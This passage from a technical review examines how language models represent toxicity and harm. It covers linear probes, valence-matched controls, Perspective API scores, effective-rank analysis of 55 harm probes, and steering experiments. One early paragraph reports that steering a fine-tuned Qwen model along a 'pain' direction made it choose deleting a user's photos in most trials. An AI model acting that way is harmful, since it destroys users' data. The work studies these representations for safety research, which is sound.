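Kind messages to the model also scored higher on the pain directions than ordinary conversations. Sixty new messages that praised, comforted or affirmed the model averaged −0.03, which is 0.32 above ordinary conversations, compared with 0.78 above for the hostile messages. About two-fifths of the hostile messages' rise may therefore come from talking about the model at all. This share is uncertain because some ordinary categories, such as philosophical musing, scored as high as the kind messages.

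The pain direction also affects behaviour differently from other negative directions. When the researchers added it to the hidden states of a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, the model chose deleting the user's photos over turning on a lamp in 83% of trials, compared with 10% for a sadness direction. But the steered model often named the harmful option whether it was asked which option was better or which was worse, so its choices are weak evidence of what the direction represents.

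### Unpleasant words that do no harm

The corresponding control for a toxic lexicon is a list of unpleasant but harmless words, such as "toothache" or "mildew", with the same valence ratings as the toxic words. A direction that tracks only valence will score these words like the toxic ones, while one that tracks harm will score them like the neutral ones. A list of pleasant words would show whether the direction responds to emotional words in general.

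Researchers can also correct for valence statistically. Hollowell noticed that 93 of his 171 emotions lay on the negative half of the model's valence axis. To find out whether the model or the word list caused this, he predicted each emotion's position from its NRC-VAD rating and examined the differences. The ratings covered 161 emotions and predicted that 101 would be on the negative side, but only 88 were. The negative tilt therefore came from the list. For a toxic lexicon, the equivalent regression is

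$$\text{projection} = a + b \cdot \text{valence} + c \cdot \text{toxic} + \text{error}$$

where "toxic" is 1 for words in the lexicon and 0 for all others. The coefficient $c$ shows how far toxic words lie from where their valence would place them.

Noisy ratings can make $c$ differ from zero even if the model represents only valence. If 80% of the variation in ratings within each list reflects real differences in valence and the rest is noise, the regression removes only 80% of the valence gap. The remaining 20% looks like an effect of harm, and with thousands of words it would be statistically significant. Matching word by word has the same problem, because a harmless word with an extremely low rating is probably less unpleasant than its rating suggests.

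Some toxic words have no harmless match, because few harmless things are as unpleasant as the worst slurs. Many words with equally low ratings are likely to name atrocities, violent crimes or fatal diseases, and using one of these, such as "genocide", as a harmless control puts a harm word on the neutral list. Leaving out the worst slurs avoids this, but the result then applies only to milder words. The regression can keep the slurs, but it has to extrapolate to them from milder words and assumes that the relation between valence and projection stays linear.

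Some toxic word lists include gambling or sexual terms, which people may not find unpleasant. If a probe scores these terms close to slurs and far from neutral words of the same valence, unpleasantness cannot explain the scores. The terms and the slurs could still score alike because they share a register or appear in the same kinds of text.

### Removing valence from the vectors

Subtracting each vector's projection onto a valence direction, a seemingly easier alternative to finding matched words, does not remove all the information about valence. Radwan and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using Qwen3-4B's hidden states, and it reached an AUC of 0.909. After they removed their valence direction and trained a new probe, the AUC was still 0.907.

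Radwan obtained a much larger effect by removing the direction at every layer and keeping the original classifier. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points in three models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The effect was most likely larger because the classifier, which relied on the valence direction, was not retrained. A newly trained probe can find the same information elsewhere in the hidden state.

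Removing one valence direction from word vectors may leave other valence information behind, which could still separate toxic words from neutral ones. A researcher can test for this by training a new probe on the altered vectors and checking whether it predicts human valence ratings.

### Whether unpleasantness is part of toxicity

A more basic objection is that valence should not be removed at all. Perspective API defines toxicity in terms of rudeness and disrespect, both of which involve a negative evaluation of someone. A slur that expressed no contempt would hardly differ from the neutral name for the same group. On this view, negative valence is essential to toxicity, so subtracting all valence removes part of what the probe is meant to detect.

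The objection is strongest for slurs and insults, which exist to express a negative attitude. It is weaker for words such as "bomb" and "fraud". These name harmful things, but people can use them without disparaging anyone.

Valence ratings also combine two kinds of unpleasantness. "Toothache" is unpleasant because toothaches are, while a slur is unpleasant because of the contempt it expresses. Words matched on these ratings are equally unpleasant overall but can be unpleasant for different reasons, so a model that represents contempt separately could still distinguish a slur from "toothache". Matching also removes whatever contempt and ordinary unpleasantness have in common, so any remaining gap between the lists may understate how strongly the model represents toxicity.

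Even if unpleasantness is part of what makes slurs toxic, a direction does not represent toxicity if it gives slurs the same scores as harmless words that are equally unpleasant, such as "toothache". Similarly, every murder involves a death, but a detector that responds equally to every death cannot distinguish murders from other deaths.

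## Six kinds of toxicity across the layers of twenty language models

Matched word lists test whether a model's representations reflect more than unpleasantness, but they cannot show how it represents different kinds of harm in running text. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied this with whole prompts and more than 20 versions of language models. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict six toxicity scores: general toxicity, profanity, insults, sexually explicit language, identity attacks and threats.

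The probes worked best in the first third of the layers. They predicted kinds of toxicity that depend on single words, such as profanity, better than threats. However, the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which also reacts to single words, so the probes may partly have detected particular words.

### The prompts and their scores

To build *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages linked from Reddit, scored them with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half to get a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average, and a continuation. Waldis and colleagues kept 22,000 of these 100,000 prompts, and the scores of this sample did not differ significantly from those of the full set.

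| Kind | Perspective's description | Average prompt score | Word sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable; likely to make people leave | 0.19 | Positive |
| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language | 0.12 | Positive |
| Insult | Insulting or inflammatory towards a person or group | 0.10 | Near zero or negative |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or body parts | 0.08 | Positive |
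| Identity attack | Hateful towards someone because of their identity | 0.06 | Near zero or negative |
| Threat | Intention to inflict pain, injury or violence | 0.04 | Near zero or negative |

The scores for general toxicity, profanity and insults correlate strongly with one another, so the six scores probably describe fewer than six distinct kinds of harm. Threats, identity attacks and sexual content correlate only weakly with the rest.

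The last column shows how much each score depends on single words. Waldis and colleagues define the word sensitivity of a prompt $I$ as the score of its most toxic word minus the score of the whole prompt:

$$\zeta = \max_{w \in I} t_w - t_I$$

Suppose "the damn bus is late again" scores 0.60 for profanity and "damn" alone scores 0.80. The word sensitivity is 0.20, because the harmless words around "damn" lower the sentence's score. "We know where your children go to school" might score 0.50 as a threat although its highest-scoring word scores only 0.05. Its word sensitivity would be −0.45.

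The averages are less informative for threats than for profanity. The average prompt score for threats is 0.04, and no word can score below zero, so the average word sensitivity cannot fall below −0.04. Most prompts contain no threat, and for these prompts both terms in the formula are close to zero. An average over prompts with high threat scores would show more clearly how much threats depend on context.

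### Four set-ups for the probes

Each model continued each prompt 25 times. At every layer, the team averaged the hidden states over the prompt tokens and, separately, over the output tokens. They trained linear probes on these averages and evaluated them by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over the six kinds of toxicity and six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

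| Set-up | Hidden states from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Output | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Output | Output | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 outputs | 0.67 |

The Forward result shows that information about the prompt's toxicity reaches the hidden states of the output. The correlation took six layers to pass 0.60, which fits a gradual transfer through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in the text. In the Backward set-up, the probe predicts the toxicity of text the model has not yet written. It could do this partly by detecting the prompt's toxicity, since more toxic prompts tended to lead to more toxic outputs.

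Averaging over tokens ties these probes closely to word lists. A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, applied to the average of $n$ hidden states, predicts

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i + b$$

so its prediction is an average of one score per token. At the input embeddings, each token's score is the same in every sentence, which makes the probe a toxic lexicon with learned weights. In later layers, a token's score can also depend on the words before it. The gain from the input embeddings to the best layer is therefore a rough measure of what context adds.

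### How the six kinds differ

Correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and declined through the other two thirds. The results also became less stable in later layers. The probes at layers 1 and 23 reached similar correlations, but the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

The probes predicted general toxicity and other word-sensitive kinds better than context-dependent ones such as threats. Their performance peaked in the lower layers for sexually explicit language. For identity attacks it peaked later, at layer 7, which is still early for models of this size, which have 32 layers. Waldis and colleagues attribute the pattern to lower layers generally representing surface features such as word choice, while context takes more layers to process.

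The weaker results for threats have another possible explanation, which is that threats are rare in the data. If a fitted probe's errors have standard deviation $e$ and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

With errors of 0.1, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.60 when the spread of scores falls from 0.2 to 0.125. A category in which nearly every prompt scores close to zero can therefore have a low correlation even if the probe's errors are no larger than for other categories. In this dataset, the word-sensitive kinds also tend to have higher average scores, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Sampling prompts so that each kind had a similar spread of scores would help separate them.

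The toxicity of the outputs also differed by kind. After toxic prompts, the most toxic of the 25 outputs averaged 0.67 for sexual content and 0.54 for threats. It exceeded the human continuation by 0.36 for profanity, but by only 0.13 for threats. Waldis and colleagues conclude that models amplify toxicity more than people do, but they compare the worst of 25 outputs with a single human continuation, which would make models appear more toxic even if people wrote equally toxic text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, also found that, after toxic prompts, models not trained to follow instructions produced more profanity, insults and sexual content than threats and identity attacks.

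### What happens when a layer is skipped

Of the six kinds of toxicity, models produced more of the kinds that the probes predicted best, with a correlation of up to 0.81. However, models whose output states contained more information about the prompt's toxicity wrote less toxic text after toxic prompts, with a correlation of −0.89 across models.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could account for much of the second correlation. Across six pretrained models, tuning lowered the average toxicity of the output after toxic prompts from 0.62 to 0.33 and made the prompt's toxicity easier to detect in the hidden states, especially for threats and insults.

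To test for a causal link, Waldis and colleagues skipped layers 2 to 10, one at a time, in the pretrained version of OLMo, an openly released model. They chose these layers because the probes did especially well there. The toxicity of the worst output rose by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7. It rose by as much as 16.0 for profanity but only slightly for threats. These figures are apparently in hundredths, since the toxicity scale runs from 0 to 1. The team concludes that information about the prompt's toxicity causes models to write less toxic text.

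The experiment shows that these layers affect how toxic the output is, but skipping a layer removes everything it would have added to the hidden states, including whatever it contributes to grammar, topic or fluency. It also leaves in place any information about toxicity that earlier layers added. A model with layers skipped might swear more just because it follows the text less well. Skipping layers where the probes do poorly would show whether the effect is specific to layers that represent toxicity strongly.

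Another result from the same study conflicts with the causal claim. The team examined three models that other researchers had made less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. These models wrote less toxic text, but the probes recovered less information about toxicity from them at every layer. The probes also recovered less information about the number of words in the prompt, so DPO had changed more than toxicity. A more specific test would remove only the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction, as Radwan did for valence.

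### Reading weight vectors as lists of words

An earlier study placed toxicity higher in the network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-medium, an older and much smaller model with 24 layers. They trained a linear probe to sort about 560,000 online comments into toxic and non-toxic, using the last layer's hidden states averaged over each comment. The probe reached 94% accuracy, but the strength of that result depends on the share of toxic comments. If a tenth were toxic, labeling every comment non-toxic would be 90% accurate.

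The team then looked for weights in the model that point in the same direction as the probe. Every layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state $x$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Training fixes the vectors $v_i$, and the text determines the coefficient $m_i(x)$ that scales each one. GPT-2-medium has 4,096 of these vectors per layer, or about 98,000 in total. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe.

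These vectors have the same number of entries as the token embeddings, so it is possible to read them as lists of words. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the hidden state multiplies the relative probability of a token with embedding $e$ by

$$\exp(m_i\, e \cdot v_i)$$

When $m_i$ is positive, the tokens with the largest dot product $e \cdot v_i$ gain the most. Ranking the vocabulary by this product shows which words the vector promotes.

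One vector in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". One in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". In layer 19, one promotes sexual terms and another promotes swear words together with "garbage" and "trash". The probe had learned only to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, so these groupings did not come from category labels. The groupings resemble harm categories, but unpleasantness would explain "garbage" and "shameful" just as well, and a shared topic could explain the sexual terms.

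Lee and colleagues tested the vectors by subtracting them from the last layer's hidden state while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with the probe vector and to 0.305 with a single MLP vector from layer 19. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

This test shows that the vectors influence which words the model writes. It is weaker evidence that they represent harm, because subtracting them works much like a soft ban on a list of swear words. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the last hidden state lowers a token's score by roughly $\alpha\, e \cdot v$, so the words at the top of the vector's list lose the most. Perspective API then measured the result, and it gives lower toxicity scores to text with fewer swear words.

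Later work also found that such vectors explain only part of how models become less toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied four models, including GPT-2-medium, and attributed 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to MLP units associated with toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread across all the MLP units.

### Why the two methods point to different layers

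The vectors that Lee and colleagues list come from layers 12 to 19 of 24, whereas the probes of Waldis and colleagues peaked in the first third of the layers. Both results can be correct because the methods measure different things. A probe on the prompt's hidden states measures how much information they contain about text the model has already received, while reading a weight vector as words shows what the vector contributes to the next token. An insult in the prompt can therefore be detectable in early layers even if much later layers determine whether the model produces another one.

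*Redefining Experts* draws a similar distinction, arguing that earlier work on reducing toxicity confused the parts of a model that detect toxic text with the parts that generate it.

The method used to search GPT-2's weights may also favour upper layers. Lee and colleagues trained their probe only on the last layer, then compared its direction with weights from every layer. If lower layers represent toxicity along a different direction, their vectors will have a low cosine with the probe and the search will miss them. Translating vectors into words has a similar bias, since hidden states near the end of the network are closer to the form the model uses to choose its next token. Training a separate probe at each layer of GPT-2 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the difference in models.

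### Scores that react to single words

The main finding is partly circular because Perspective API scored the prompts, the outputs and the single words used to measure word sensitivity. Suppose Perspective detected profanity from swear words alone but used subtler cues for threats. Probes would then predict profanity better than threats even if the language model represented neither concept, because its hidden states retain information about which words appeared.

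There is good evidence that Perspective reacts to single words. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores correlated at 0.43 with the frequency of swear words in the prompts. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) cites an earlier finding that "I am a blind person" scored significantly higher than "I am a tall person". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, cites a test in which an abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. It also reports that Perspective often flags slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and misses hate that takes background knowledge to recognize.

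Still, Perspective does more than count swear words. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variation in the scores. Gehman and colleagues' own judgments correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for 100 web documents and at 0.65 for 100 texts written by GPT-2.

Even so, a probe that predicts Perspective well need not predict human judgment equally well. If a probe correlates with Perspective at $r_1$, and Perspective correlates with people at $r_2$, the correlation between the probe and people is only guaranteed to be at least

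$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

When both values are 0.83, as they are for the prompts and the web documents, this gives 0.38. When they are 0.72 and 0.65, as they are for the outputs and the GPT-2 texts, it gives −0.06, so there might be no relation. The true values are probably much higher, and the people judged different texts from those used with the probes. But the calculation shows why the probes need testing against human labels.

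The scores have also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's Jigsaw unit retrained Perspective without announcing it, and that when the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* were later rescored, 49% fewer were labelled toxic. The prompts' average toxicity score was 0.29 in the original release but 0.19 in the study by Waldis and colleagues, which suggests that the study used newer scores.

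Exact replication will soon be even harder because Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts, which preserves a baseline for existing datasets but doesn't provide scores for new model outputs.

### What the control tasks rule out

Waldis and colleagues checked their probes by shuffling the toxicity scores among the prompts and training again. The probes did far worse on the shuffled scores, which the team took as evidence that the probes could not learn random patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes similar checks, called control tasks, in which inputs get random labels. It treats a large gap between performance on the real and random labels as a sign that the representation contains the property.

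Shuffling the scores cannot rule out vocabulary as the explanation, because it breaks the link between scores and words as well as the link between scores and harm. After shuffling, a prompt full of swear words is as likely to have a low score as a high one, so a probe that recognizes swear words fails too. On held-out prompts, the expected correlation is zero for any probe, however powerful, because nothing in a prompt predicts a randomly assigned score.

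The original control task was different. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed by memorizing each word's label. In their part-of-speech test, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so it had considerable capacity to memorize.

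Hewitt and Liang also compared how well different layers represent a property. In ELMo, an earlier language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%). But the gap between accuracy on real labels and on random ones was larger in the second layer (31.4 percentage points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's probes may be more accurate because word identity is easier to extract from that layer. The early peak for toxicity could have the same cause.

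Waldis and colleagues also measured how much the hidden states help compress the toxicity scores, and found a similar early peak. This supports the claim that the scores follow a regular pattern in those layers, but the scores would also compress well if that pattern were based on swear words.

A control closer to the original would give every word a random score and label each prompt with the highest score among its words. These labels would depend on vocabulary, as profanity scores seem to, but not on harm. If probes predicted them nearly as well as the real scores, and in the same layers, recognizing words would be enough to explain the results for profanity. Threats would need a different control, in which some prompts make a threat and others use the same words to report one.

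## Fifty-five harm categories and one dominant direction

A language model could represent different kinds of harm along unrelated directions or along one shared direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that nearly all of them pointed the same way. But they trained every probe to distinguish its harm from the same ten safe prompts. This alone would give the probes something in common, so the result does not show that the model represents the 55 harms along one direction.

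### A toxic subspace from masked words

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings*, made an early claim that toxicity occupies only a few directions. They used a classifier to find the words that made a sentence toxic, such as "idiot", and replaced them with a mask token until the sentence's estimated probability of being toxic fell below 0.25. They subtracted BERT's vector for the masked sentence from its vector for the original, and computed the principal components of these differences. Seven components formed the toxic subspace.

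The team then removed each sentence's projection onto this subspace. A classifier trained on the original vectors flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments before the removal and 14 after it. Removing the same subspace from comments on another website reduced the number of toxic comments flagged from 834 to 3.

The team did not retrain the classifier, so these counts do not measure how much information about toxicity remains. Removing a component shifts all the sentences and can move them across the old threshold in either direction. The classifier flagged 217 of the 2,000 toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments with only the first component removed, and 1,978 with only the fifth removed.

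The differences spread about three times as far along the first component as along the second, which seems to support a low-dimensional account. But every difference is between a sentence and a version of it that contains a mask token, so the first component may partly represent the mask. In a master's thesis on the same idea, *Sentence Level Embedding Detoxification via Toxic Component Removal*, Wang (2022) claims, more modestly, that removing the toxic component reduces the number of toxic representations.

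### Fifty-five probes and ten safe prompts

Shah and colleagues took their harms from CatQA, a set of 550 questions that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria wrote with the help of a language model for *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024). CatQA's 11 categories are based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and each has five subcategories of ten questions. The categories include hate and malware, but also political campaigning and financial advice, so the set covers prohibited requests more than toxic language.

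For each subcategory and layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shah and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish tokens in the ten harmful questions from tokens in ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They trained the probes on the attention block's output, which each layer adds to the hidden state. Every token took the label of its prompt, so "the" counted as harmful in a harmful question.

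Accuracy averaged 0.90 on held-out data but was only 0.65 on new datasets. For the second test, the team applied the highest of the 55 scores to 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems.

The held-out accuracy may be inflated. Shah and colleagues do not say whether they held out whole prompts or individual tokens. If they held out a tenth of the 20 prompts in each subcategory, they tested on two prompts at a time, and accuracy would probably vary widely between subcategories. It hardly varied, which suggests that they held out tokens, so parts of the same prompt appeared in both training and test data.

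The questions also share wording, since all 55 examples that Bhardwaj and colleagues print begin with "How can I". Llama computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for these three words are identical in every question that opens with them. If the team held out individual tokens rather than whole questions, the training data contained exact copies of some test vectors.

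### Effective rank

Each probe has a weight vector, and Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The squared singular value $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount that direction $k$ captures, also known as its energy. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, $K$, that together hold at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

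$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\geq\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2)$$

Suppose there are only three probes, with the weight vectors

$$w_1 = (5, 1, 0, 0), \qquad w_2 = (5, 0, 1, 0), \qquad w_3 = (5, 0, 0, 1)$$

Each vector has a squared length of 26, so the total is 78. The squared singular values are 76, 1 and 1. The first direction holds 97% of the energy, so the effective rank at $\tau = 0.95$ is 1.

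Yet the last three entries identify each probe perfectly. The large first entry hides these differences because the decomposition does not subtract the average vector. Subtracting it first would leave two directions with equal energy and an effective rank of 2.

With $\tau = 0.95$, Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. If the 55 vectors are equally long and equally far apart, as in the example, this means the cosine between any two of them is at least about 0.95. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave a similar result, but only at a lower $\tau$.

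### What the shared safe prompts add

The effect of the safe prompts is easiest to see if each weight vector is approximately a difference of means. Write $\mu_k$ for the average vector of harm $k$, $\mu_S$ for the average of the safe prompts and $\bar\mu$ for the average over all 55 harms. Then

$$w_k \approx \mu_k - \mu_S = (\bar\mu - \mu_S) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu)$$

The first bracket is the same for every probe. It contains whatever distinguishes the average CatQA question from the ten Alpaca prompts, which includes harm but also the opening "How can I", the topics and any peculiarities of those ten prompts.

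Part of this common component would arise even if the prompts did not differ in harm at all. Suppose every prompt came from the same source. The average of ten prompts would still miss the source's true average by some random error, so that $w_k = e_k - e_S$. The error $e_S$ of the safe prompts appears in all 55 vectors. If the errors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the first direction holds

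$$\frac{56}{110} \approx 51\%$$

of the energy. With a separate safe set for each harm, it would hold only one fifty-fifth, or about 2%.

The measured 95% is well above 51%, so CatQA and the Alpaca prompts probably differ systematically. But the decomposition cannot show whether they differ in harm or in form. A difference in form can be trivial. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every prompt in AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, ended with a full stop, while Alpaca prompts almost never did. Punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting any directions.

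*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) describes a method that collects safe and unsafe examples for every category, so each harm has its own baseline. Drawing 55 separate baseline sets from Alpaca would remove the shared random error, but not the systematic difference between Alpaca and CatQA.

A researcher can test whether the model distinguishes two harms by training a classifier to tell one from the other. The difference of means for this classifier is $\mu_i - \mu_j$, which doesn't depend on the safe prompts. In the three-probe example, $w_1 - w_2 = (0, 1, -1, 0)$, so the large first entry cancels. Such a classifier could separate weapons from data theft perfectly even if the probes had an effective rank of 1, and it could fail completely even if both probes distinguished their harms from safe prompts.

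Shah and colleagues did not report this test, but they clustered the 55 weight vectors and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories. The clustering depends on distances between vectors, so a component they all share does not affect it. Agreement was at chance. The adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is expected by chance, averaged 0.0003, and its highest value in any layer was 0.072.

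This is better evidence that the probes contain little information about the categories than the effective rank is. It does not show that the model lacks that information, because ten questions per category may be too few to estimate what is specific to each harm. CatQA's categories also overlap. For example, it lists "weapons" under illegal activity and "weapon making" under physical harm.

### Removing a direction and training again

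Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the vectors and trained a new probe. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Because the new probes were also linear, this shows only that harmful and safe tokens differ along more than one direction. It doesn't support their suggestion that the harms may have a nonlinear representation. The new probes again largely shared one direction, which held at least 84% of the energy in every layer.

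Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four smaller instruction-tuned models and got a very different result. After the harm direction was removed, a newly fitted direction reached an average AUC of only 0.598. One likely reason is that Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means, which gives the harmful and harmless examples used for fitting the same average, so a linear classifier can do little to separate them. Removing a trained probe's weight vector leaves part of the gap between the averages, unless the vector is parallel to that gap. Llorente-Saguer also used one vector per prompt instead of one per token.

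A dominant direction also depends on how researchers read the hidden states. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the highest value of each hidden-state entry across a prompt's tokens, and another from the last token alone. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer.

Shah and colleagues found that removing the dominant direction inside Llama had the same effect as removing all 55 directions, and took this as further support for a low rank. However, each removal raised the number of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts by only two, from 89 to 91. Steering the model away from the dominant direction raised the number to as high as 100, but the team did not compare this with steering equally strongly along random directions.

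### Which words score high

Shah and colleagues scored the words in 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to see what the probes respond to. The table lists the ten highest-scoring words for four of the harms.

| Harm | Layer | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Employment scams | 11 | priority, website, stopped, warned, culprit, chief, say, features, top, high |
| Weapons | 16 | Talal, the, Halifax, security, Fairfield, spokesman, beyond, precise, experience, terrorism |
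| Data theft | 19 | the, Fairfield, Talal, Halifax, security, beyond, spokesman, precise, experience, hardware |
| Racial or ethnic hate | 19 | quantify, wants, within, better, Will, statement, terrorism, fortunes, effective, than |

The lists for weapons and data theft share nine of their ten words. This fits the finding that the probes have a large common component, but the words do not suggest that the component represents harm. "Spokesman", "security" and place names are typical of news reports, which resemble neither CatQA questions nor Alpaca instructions. The list for racial or ethnic hate contains no slurs or group names.

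The training labels help explain why "the" and "say" can score high. Each probe had to classify every token of a harmful question as harmful, including function words. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the words are harmless and unrelated to the category, and suggest that the probes may capture patterns of usage instead of explicit harm.

In the team's coloured displays of single prompts about weapons, "weapons", "attack" and "chemical" consistently score high. These displays look more convincing partly because the team chose prompts that contained high-scoring words and rescaled the scores so that the highest in each display became 1. Every prompt therefore has at least one word in the strongest colour, even if all its original scores were low.

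The probes also gave high scores to sensitive words in harmless sentences. "Weapons" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and "other cooking weapons". "Threat" scored 0.85 in a thunderstorm warning, and "confidential" scored 0.81 when it described a club's secret recipe. In the chef sentence, the probe gave a high score even though the words that make the meaning clear come before "weapons" and gave the model the context it needed.

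### Harms compared on matched prompts

A direction common to many harms may still exist. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports one in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, using a different training set. Across categories of harm, the projections of harmful prompts onto these directions were near zero in about the first eight layers and rose after that.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured what each category adds to this common part. They used CatQA's 11 categories but paired each harmful prompt with its own harmless prompt, similar in topic and form, instead of using the shared safe set. For example, one pair contrasts a plan for growing illegal cannabis with a plan for growing tomatoes. This pairing removes much of the difference in wording between harmful and harmless prompts.

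The team computed a vector for each category as the difference of means over 100 pairs, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They computed a general harm vector in the same way from pairs covering all the categories, then removed each category vector's component along it.

The remainder is at right angles to the general harm vector. It could represent only the topic, or it could contain information about harm that this vector misses. To find out, the researchers added it to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm.

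The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate remainder raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for illegal activity. The remainders for fraud, malware and several other categories had little or no effect. The order of the categories was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The team scaled all the remainders to the same length within each model, so the differences between categories do not simply reflect the strength of the intervention.

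These results are evidence against a single harm direction, but the prompt pairs do not isolate harm perfectly. One hate pair matches a request for a post mocking an ethnic group with a request for a post celebrating one, so the two prompts also differ in sentiment. An adult-content pair matches a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, which also differ in vocabulary.

Park and colleagues also added a remainder at one layer and measured the hidden states at later layers. Most remainders moved these states towards the general harm vector more than random directions did, even though the remainders had no component along that vector at the layer where the team added them. Later layers may therefore turn signals about particular harms into a common one. If so, harms that share a direction in a late layer could still have separate representations in earlier layers.

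### Clusters of harmful texts

*HarmProfile* compares harms with one another, without a safe baseline. In its t-SNE plot of texts by 23 language models, privacy violations, hate and sexual content each form a tight cluster, while fraud and illicit activity are more spread out. *HarmProfile* attributes the wider spread to the greater variety of ways models can produce some harms.

These clusters are compatible with the low effective rank that Shah and colleagues found, because vectors can nearly share a direction and still differ from one another, as in the three-probe example. The two studies also measure different things, since HarmProfile uses embeddings of finished texts rather than the hidden states of the models that wrote them. Like the Hurtlex clusters, HarmProfile's clusters could reflect topic as much as harm.

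The contrast between tight and diffuse categories may partly come from how the study defines and samples them. Fraud has six subcategories, ranging from phishing to academic dishonesty, and illicit activity has six, ranging from drugs to gambling. Hate and privacy have three each, and sexual content has four. A broader category would spread out more even if each of its subcategories were compact.

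The hate category also has 9,767 texts, about twice as many as most categories. A single model generated more than 5,000 hateful texts for a separate experiment on hatred of protected groups, so roughly half of the hate cluster may come from one model and cover one narrow topic.

The plot is weak evidence of how compact the categories are. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) warns against reading much into the size of t-SNE clusters, because the method distorts scale. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely far from all the others, and found that it often places distant outliers in clusters. A tight group in the plot could therefore include texts that are far apart in the original space. HarmProfile adds density curves for each category, but these use the same plot's coordinates.

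A better test would measure the average distance between the original embeddings within each subcategory, using equal numbers of texts from each model. If hate and sexual content remained compact, that would fit the large remainders that Park and colleagues found for hate and adult content. Vocabulary could still explain both results, since slurs and sexual terms are distinctive, whereas a fraudulent invoice uses much the same words as an honest one.

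## A refusal score for 71,583 words

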